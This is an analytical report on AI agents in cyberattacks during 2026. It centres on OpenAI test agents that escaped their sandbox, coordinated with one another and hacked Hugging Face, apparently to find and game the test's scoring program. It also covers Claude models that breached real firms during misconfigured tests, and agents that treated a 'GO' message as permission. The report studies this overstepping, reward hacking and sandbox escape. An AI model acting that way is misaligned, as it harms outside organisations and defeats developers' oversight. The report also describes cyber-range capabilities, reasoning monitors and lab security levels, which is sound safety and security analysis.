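On 8 July the agents found a new way to reach the internet and built another message board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work.

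On 9 July an agent took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and agents later used it as a base. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board.

The break-in began on 11 July. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed files, first to obtain secrets and then to run commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine, they had administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of linked servers). By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, private network and staff messaging, and copied four private code repositories.

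According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym. The company also reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

OpenAI's staff had started the test, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any step of the break-in. The attack was autonomous and included discovering new flaws, four months before Google reported that attackers had automated this. The two accounts are compatible because Google's report describes people who had set out to attack others.

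### How OpenAI learned that it was the source

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and this system detected the intrusion. But techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* notes that the system connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team. Much of the break-in happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

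The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours when it would normally have taken days. Other organisations can prepare by choosing and testing a local model before they need one.

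When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. It had reported the case to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI detected unusual use of credentials in its research network. Responders traced this to an account on an outside storage service, where agents had been keeping files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. The programmer Simon Willison calls this exchange his favourite detail of the case in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental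 attack* (2026). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Identifying the source took a week from the end of the intrusion and depended partly on luck. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network set off the alarm on 19 July, but those attacks had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done.

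### Why the agents did it

METR describes agents that joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. Another hesitated until a message saying "GO" appeared on the board, and treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to take part. The agents' reasoning contradicts a Fortune (2026) heading of 29 July, "The AI didn't know it was hacking", which appeared a month before OpenAI and METR quoted that reasoning.

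METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. Early reports said they were looking for the answers to the test, but they could already produce the flags. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had found a universal way to cheat within four hours. However, they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

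OpenAI thinks training encouraged such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a high score, which made it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its alignment work, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, had failed as much as its security.

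METR's findings carry more weight than a company's account of its own mistakes, but they have limits. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the period they could examine. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR did not examine the causes in training or check OpenAI's report. It has since called for independent investigations of those causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

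### Misconfigured tests and failures of isolation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, each working on a different exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to these incidents, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*.

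A configuration error had left the Claude models with internet access, so they did not have to break out, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic says the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test ran | OpenAI's research network | An outside supplier's test environment |
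| What failed | Isolation, through previously unknown flaws | Configuration, which left internet access open |
| What the agents took the target to be | A real outside company, in many cases | Part of a simulation, by Anthropic's account |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old records |
| Time until the developer knew | 9 days from the start of the break-in | About three months for the earliest case |

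The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A developer can prevent most misconfigurations by checking, before each test, that the sandbox has no connection to the internet. That check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because their sandbox had no direct connection and they got out through a service that did. Containing agents that can find new flaws requires several independent barriers and someone watching what the agents do.

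Anthropic's misconfigured tests may be at least as worrying as OpenAI's incident. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed anything. An agent that believes its target is fictional has no reason to hold back, whereas some of OpenAI's agents stopped when they realised that Hugging Face was real.

The attack on Hugging Face is separate from the incidents Meta and Google have had in tests involving Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, and from a case concerning the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as separate.

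### How often agents overstep in tests

AISI, a British government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 122 test runs with internet access. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs (8%).

In a fully simulated environment, AISI also gave agents the chance to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The attack was not part of the agents' task. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed it in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the Astra tests.

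The newer model was therefore more than four times as likely to complete an attack that nobody had requested. An agent has to both attempt such an attack and be skilled enough to finish it, so a more skilled model could score higher without being any more inclined to break rules.

Customers' agents probably overstep much less often. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public products could reduce its research agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But developers often remove such protections when they test a model's full abilities, so AISI's conditions are closer to a laboratory's own hacking tests than to ordinary use.

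Even very rare failures matter to an organisation that runs many tests. Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 runs. At that rate, a laboratory running 1,000 similar tests a day would expect an unauthorised break-in roughly every three and a half weeks.

### What changes for a laboratory

Most threat models describe how outsiders might get in. After these cases, an AI laboratory also has to consider how its own systems might attack someone else. It needs to monitor traffic leaving its test environments as well as traffic entering them, and to be able to match its records quickly with those of a victim it has never heard of. Hugging Face's investigators had records containing the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI could have recognised that name immediately if it had seen it.

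A laboratory's agents resemble employees who misuse their access. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the package service, and they used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar defences against such misuse, such as giving each program only the access it needs, letting credentials expire quickly and monitoring how programs use them.

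The comparison with employees has limits, however. A dishonest employee rarely has 700 colleagues who will help within hours. Dismissing the employee also removes the threat, whereas shutting down an agent may not, because other agents can use what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and the code to use it, both left over from the earlier activity, and used them to regain administrator control. A laboratory that shuts down a misbehaving model therefore also has to find and delete what the model stored, and replace every credential it could have read.

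A test supplier's mistake can make a laboratory responsible for a break-in, as happened when Anthropic's models got out through an outside supplier's environment. Organisations that host tests or their answers can also become targets. The agents searched Hugging Face and the Modal customer's application because both held material related to hacking tests. A small safety group that publishes a difficult test should expect agents to look for its scoring program, and should store it separately from anything else of value.

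### The developers' changes, and the law

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model five days later. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It now requires stronger sandboxes for risky tests, with two separate layers of network isolation.

OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitor, so the test is a favourable one. A future model might also write less about what it is doing.

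For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face, but would be too slow against agents like those in the PaperCut campaign, which took only seconds at their fastest. OpenAI is working towards shutting down the most dangerous runs automatically.

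Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and told the affected organisations and its supplier four days later. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* quotes Anthropic's promise to make the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists tighter security, organisational changes and a temporary halt in training, though Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments.

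Schneier on Security asks why nobody has brought charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A likely obstacle is that the law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI or Anthropic decided to enter the victims' systems. The press has reported a lawsuit in California. Civil claims can rest on negligence, which doesn't require intent, and OpenAI's record of the warnings it received in May and June could be important evidence in such a case.

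## What can attackers do with AI, and how good is the evidence?

Single cases show what some attackers have done with AI agents, but not how common such attacks are or how much more the same models could do. Counts of what attackers ask a model to do help answer the first question, and tests of how far a model gets in a simulated network help answer the second.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

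In their year-long study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues worked from a summary of what each account had done with Claude and matched the methods in it to entries in ATT&CK. Together the accounts covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
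| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 6.5% leaves out attackers who moved through a network by hand or with another company's model, so it doesn't measure how common lateral movement is.

The three researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The average was 46.8. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and this technique was the best predictor of a high score. Part of this link may come from how the score is calculated, since a model that helps inside a live network contributes more to the harm than one that drafts a script.

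The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, requests to list a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers seem to have moved from preparing attacks towards working inside networks.

Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may explain some of the rise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 600 low-risk attackers and 400 at medium risk or higher use Claude in each half-year. In the first half-year, Anthropic catches 180 of the low-risk attackers and 90 of the riskier ones, so the riskier group makes up a third of its cases. If it catches 180 and 230 in the second, that share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to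 become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts. That is a large improvement for half a year, so some of the change is probably real. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and an attack on a live network may leave more detail than a request for a script.

Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the other parts of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of their variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation (r = 0.27), and it made no difference whether people used Claude through a chat window or a coding agent.

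These weak correlations support the view that AI lets less skilled people do dangerous things, but they would probably be stronger in a sample of all attackers. An unskilled person who makes a few crude requests may never come to an investigator's attention, whereas an unskilled person who runs an ambitious agent does. Leaving out unskilled people who attempt little makes skill look less important than it is.

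### Why ATT&CK has no entry for the agent's main contribution

Each step an agent takes, such as scanning a network or logging in with a stolen password, is an old technique with its own entry in ATT&CK. Software now decides which step comes next, but ATT&CK doesn't cover this because it lists individual techniques, not the decisions that link them.

ATT&CK would give the same three entries to a person who scans a network, steals a password and copies a database over two weeks and to an agent that does the same in an afternoon. GTG-1002 is a real example, since its list of techniques looks ordinary. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones, for when an agent chooses targets or changes direction without a person. Until then, a security team that uses ATT&CK as a checklist also needs to record how long each step took and whether a person or an agent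 decided on it.

### How far models get in a simulated network

AISI measures ability directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete an attack from start to finish. The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a whole company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

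AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few for this difference to be strong evidence of progress. A model with a 45% chance of success on each run would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of progress because the earlier version had never solved it.

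AISI also estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

starting horizon × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

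By that point the tests were becoming too easy to give a reliable number. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. To keep old and new models comparable, it also limited how much text each model could process per task, which understates what the newest ones can do. The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's separate tests of software tasks imply 4.2 months.

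### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, and its designers planted a route through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range with no planted route, which AISI spent five months building with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, and AISI expected no public model to finish the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

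Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for malicious activity. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password. It has to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research network's chief administrator.

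GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which is for the fastest run.

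The models generated hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services directly, so they skipped the initial break-in. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security fixes issued since September. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off.

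Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts. AISI's earlier ranges also did not penalise models for setting off alarms. In a company with a competent security team, an intruder who needs 15 hours has to go unnoticed for most of that time, or move faster than the team responds.

Other conditions made the test harder. The small, new network had no cloud services, no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten machines that intruders often use. The models also had no internet access, which AISI had reason to restrict because its agents had acted against real people in an earlier test. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest tests after that incident and tightened its controls. A criminal's agent could search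 the web for help, and its operator could correct it when it got stuck. AISI therefore calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for the models' technical ability but not for their chances against a defended network.

### Attacks that nobody sees

Counts of real attacks include only those that someone noticed and chose to disclose. They probably over-represent careless attackers, because a more careful operator with the same tools would be missing from the record. Investigators learned about exploit_agent, the CyberStrikeAI operation in Japan and several large ARTEX attacks because the operators had left a server or database open to the internet.

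Greater awareness of AI-assisted attacks can also make them seem more common. The NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The number of attacks may have jumped, but the FBI's warning about ARTEX that month may also have led more victims to look for signs of an agent. If the share of victims who look rose from 10% to 40%, reports would quadruple even with the same number of attacks.

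Most publishers of this evidence also have something to sell. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI benefit if their models seem powerful, and security firms if attacks seem frightening. AISI and the NCSC sell neither models nor protection, which makes the Zero Energy result more credible, although AISI depends on developers for early access to models.

A commercial interest is less of a problem when a company publishes something that embarrasses it, as OpenAI did when it listed the warnings it had missed. It also matters less when someone else holds separate evidence. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack by OpenAI's agents, and Microsoft had the malware from the Russian hotel attacks.

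### Comparing the "firsts"

Publishers described several attacks in 2025 and 2026 as the first of their kind.

| Disclosed | What was first, and who said so | Human role, or limit of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI (Anthropic) | People chose the targets and approved the break-ins |
| May 2026 | Zero-day exploit believed to be developed with AI (Google) | Criminals planned the attack, which may never have happened |
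| July 2026 | Documented ransomware operation that a model drove from end to end (Sysdig) | Nobody knows who supplied the administrator's password |
| September 2026 | Breach notification to Spain's data protection agency that blames an agent (AEPD) | A person chose the target and started the agent |
| November 2026 | Discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop (Google) | Covers only the steps up to first access |

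The claims don't contradict each other, because each covers a different kind of event. They also depend on what the publisher happened to see, and companies may not have disclosed the attacks in the order that attackers learned to carry them out. A publisher can nearly always find a category narrow enough for its case to be the first in it. The third column is therefore a better guide to progress. By late 2026, some stages that had needed a person's approval a year earlier were running without a person.

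AI agents can now carry out attacks without a person in the loop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face autonomously, and both companies' records and METR's investigation document the attack. JADEPUFFER is a weaker example because of the unexplained password. Bengio and colleagues' view in February 2026 that people were still in the loop fitted the evidence at the time, but is now out of date.

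The February view has held up better for deliberate attacks. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results in most of the operations Anthropic described in September, and in the PaperCut and Vapor Panda campaigns. OpenAI's agents also had advantages few criminals could match, including an unreleased model without its usual safeguards and the computing power to run about 1,200 agents.

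### Well supported: speed, scale and breadth

The evidence for speed and scale comes from organisations working separately with different data. GreyNoise observed both in the PaperCut campaign, and CrowdStrike observed both in Vapor Panda's campaign, so errors in one company's method would not explain both cases. The evidence for breadth is also strong. Attackers, including spies, thieves and at least one activist, have used AI for all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

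In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing application, exploiting a flaw in a remote-access service, phishing, or misusing a valid account. AI agents can already do much of the work in all four.

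### Plausible: unaided break-ins at ordinary companies

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. His estimate goes well beyond an earlier NCSC forecast to 2027, which expected AI to make "elements of" an intrusion more effective. No public test has yet confirmed it on a real company's network.

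The same ability will probably reach people whom no developer can monitor. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. The gap was six to ten months in tests from 2025. When AISI compared the two groups, it warned that open models might not repeat the leading models' most recent jumps. If open models do repeat them, the conditions of the Zero Energy test will become more realistic, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

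It is also plausible that AI has contributed to the rise in exploited zero-days, and that it helps beginners more than experts. How much it helps either group is uncertain. AISI did not measure how much further a human attacker gets with the Astra models than without them.

### Not shown: stealth, new techniques and full autonomy

There is little evidence that agents have learned to evade detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the evaluation company Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% for evading detection, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Haigh likewise sees no evidence in the Zero Energy results that a model could evade a capable security team. Real cases are a poor guide because stealthy agents are the ones investigators would miss.

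No one has documented a real attack that depended on a wholly new technique. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects many more incidents because attackers can now find and exploit, on a large scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. He does not attribute the increase to new ways to attack invented by AI (Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*). The experiments in Zero Energy come closest to a counterexample, but they took place in a simulation.

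OpenAI's safety ratings don't settle the matter either. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. A model meets its definition of that level if it can either carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from only a general goal, or develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, which need not involve a new kind of attack. Testers also evidently apply different standards for "hardened". In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened and both models got through it.

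No public case shows an agent choosing a victim, breaking in and making money without a human decision along the way. Criminals still decide whom to extort and how to sell what they steal. OpenAI's agents found their own target, but they attacked it to get a better test score and earned no money. The agent that tried to use Symantec's decoy comes closest in its design, because it could look for victims and install cryptocurrency miners on their machines. Mining pays without negotiation with the victim, so it may be the first crime that an agent can complete alone. Symantec could not tell from its decoy whether the agent ever earned anything.

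## Which adversaries should an AI laboratory plan for?

An AI laboratory can't defend itself equally well against every attacker, so it has to decide which ones its security must stop. The best-known scheme for deciding this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND. The study sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways they could steal a model's weights, and describes the security needed against each class.

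### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND classifies attackers by the resources behind a single operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions. The placement of examples in the table is approximate because outsiders rarely know what an attack cost.

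| Class | Comparable to | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who rents a phishing service for $400 a month |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The hacker who tricked a way into Uber in 2022 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one employee with access | Up to $1 million | ShinyHunters |
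| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | GTG-20006 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme |

The two state classes also have resources that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve their full OC5 resources for a handful of operations.

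Each security level (SL) shares its number with the class it is meant to stop. A laboratory reaches SL1 mostly by using modern cloud services and two-factor authentication. SL2 adds the industry's best practices across the whole organisation, but does not cover insiders. At SL3, few people can access the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, and SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. RAND claims only that SL5 could "plausibly" stop most OC5 operations.

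One SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, even the most skilled thief would need 23 days to copy them. The same limit would still allow well over 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits very useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

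### The evidence behind the attack paths

The 38 attack paths fall into nine categories, from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. RAND normally included a path only if it found a real attack that had used it. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented expected a new kind of attack to work, or when several of them knew of uses that were never made public.

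Some of the incidents are mundane. Attackers got into LastPass, a password manager company, by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, though a patch had been available for more than two years. They recorded the employee's typing and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. The attackers who breached the American retailer Target got in through a heating and ventilation contractor. Other incidents required the resources of a state. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products.

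These incidents prove that each path has worked somewhere, but not that it leads to an AI laboratory's weights. To assess that, RAND relied on the judgement of 32 interviewees, who scored how feasible each path was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Eight paths scored 1 for the three lower classes but higher for at least one of the state classes, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

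The interviewees largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and the two state classes. The scores for states are therefore the least certain. They may also be too low, because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

### Which classes automation changes

RAND measured attackers' ability by their money and staff, but recent attackers have needed less of both. Jacob Klein of Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002 would have needed about ten people without AI, which is the size of an OC3 team. The activist behind GTG-50029 apparently worked alone for about a month, which matches the staff and time of an OC2 attacker, but got into at least 14 organisations and exploited an undocumented flaw. RAND puts the price of such a flaw at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would have used up an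 OC2 budget. Some large ARTEX attacks cost a few hundred dollars, which an OC1 attacker could afford.

Only states used to have access to large numbers of zero-days. RAND points out that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different problem from one with two, because the attacker with 50 can also break the monitoring software and the backup defences. GTG-10007's agents produced more than a dozen candidates in a month from one workflow. At that rate a group would have 50 candidates in about four months, though probably not all of them would be real. A criminal group that confirmed even a quarter of them would still have more zero-days than SL3 assumes.

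RAND's definitions speak of operations "comparable to" ten professionals, so one person with good agents could count as OC3 for hacking, but not for an attacker's other abilities. An agent supplies labour and some expertise, but it doesn't supply a wiretap, a friendly customs officer or a colleague inside the building. RAND puts all of these abilities on a single scale, on which each class can do whatever the classes below it can. A single class may therefore no longer fit a lone attacker, who may now be OC3 at hacking but OC1 at gaining physical access.

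*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a newer classification for the misuse of openly released models, avoids part of this problem by rating an attacker's money separately from the infrastructure the attacker already controls. This distinction suits API key thieves, who may have little money but a lot of someone else's computing power.

The next table sets the nine categories against the public cases.

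| Category of attack | Paths | Have AI agents done this in public cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Yes, on a large scale (PaperCut) |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Yes, on a large scale (GTG-50014) |
| Breaking the access controls themselves | 4 | Partly; AI helped write exploits that bypassed login checks |
| Going around the access controls | 3 | Yes, through exposed or neglected systems (GTG-50029) |
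| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Partly; distillers collected answers automatically, and GTG-50020 tricked a test system |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | Hardly; GTG-20006 redirected hotel Wi-Fi traffic |
| Physical access | 7 | No |
| Supply chain | 3 | Partly; software and online services, not hardware |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Partly; AI helped false job applicants, but there is no known case of automated bribery |

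Agents change the two lowest classes of adversary most, because these were short of the labour and expertise that agents provide. Criminal groups gain mainly in scale. State operations gain speed, but an OC5 operation already had a thousand specialists, so automation helps it less.

Bribery, physical access and hardware tampering still depend on people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts considered hardware tampering much harder than software tampering for the two lowest classes, because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long presence on site. An agent could help prepare a bribe, for instance by searching stolen records for an employee with debts, but a person would still have to make the offer.

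Automation also changes how often a laboratory is attacked. The feasibility scores describe a single operation, but RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, as when an attacker sends phishing emails to many employees. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days, which showed how cheaply an attacker can repeat a method. RAND had described this advantage as typical of states, which build their tools once and reuse them at little extra cost.

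### What attackers want besides the weights

RAND chose to study model weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research in one file. It therefore left out attacks that are unlikely to give access to the weights, such as poisoning training data.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly documented. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's and Mistral's, and both leaks apparently began with someone who had legitimately received a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of outright weight theft as of December 2025. Google has since recorded extortionists stealing companies' models, but no leading laboratory is publicly known to be among the victims. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because a thief can use copied weights in private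 and the owner, who still has the originals, may not notice.

Most of the criminals described earlier wanted things they could use or sell at once. Weights are worth little to a thief without the hardware to run a large model, whereas a stolen key works immediately. Criminals also want computing power and any data embarrassing enough to make the laboratory pay a ransom. GTG-50020 wanted a model before its release. A state could want the same thing, since a few weeks' exclusive use of a model that finds software flaws could be worth more than permanent possession of an older one.

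Staff data is useful to several kinds of attacker. Spies can use it to choose whom to recruit or impersonate, and fraudsters can use it to make a request believable. An activist like the one behind GTG-50029 might publish it. A laboratory that guarded only its weights might never ask how its outside payroll company stores personnel records.

Competitors and states may value training methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, more than a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts it to about an eighth over two years. Stolen weights give the thief one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

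Methods are also harder to protect. Limiting transfers to one megabyte a second would make stealing weights take weeks, but an employee can explain a new training trick in a minute at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore extended the scheme with 44 attack paths, including questions from a friendly stranger, leaks through former employees and reading over someone's shoulder. Their main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. A laboratory can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

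### The laboratory's own agents

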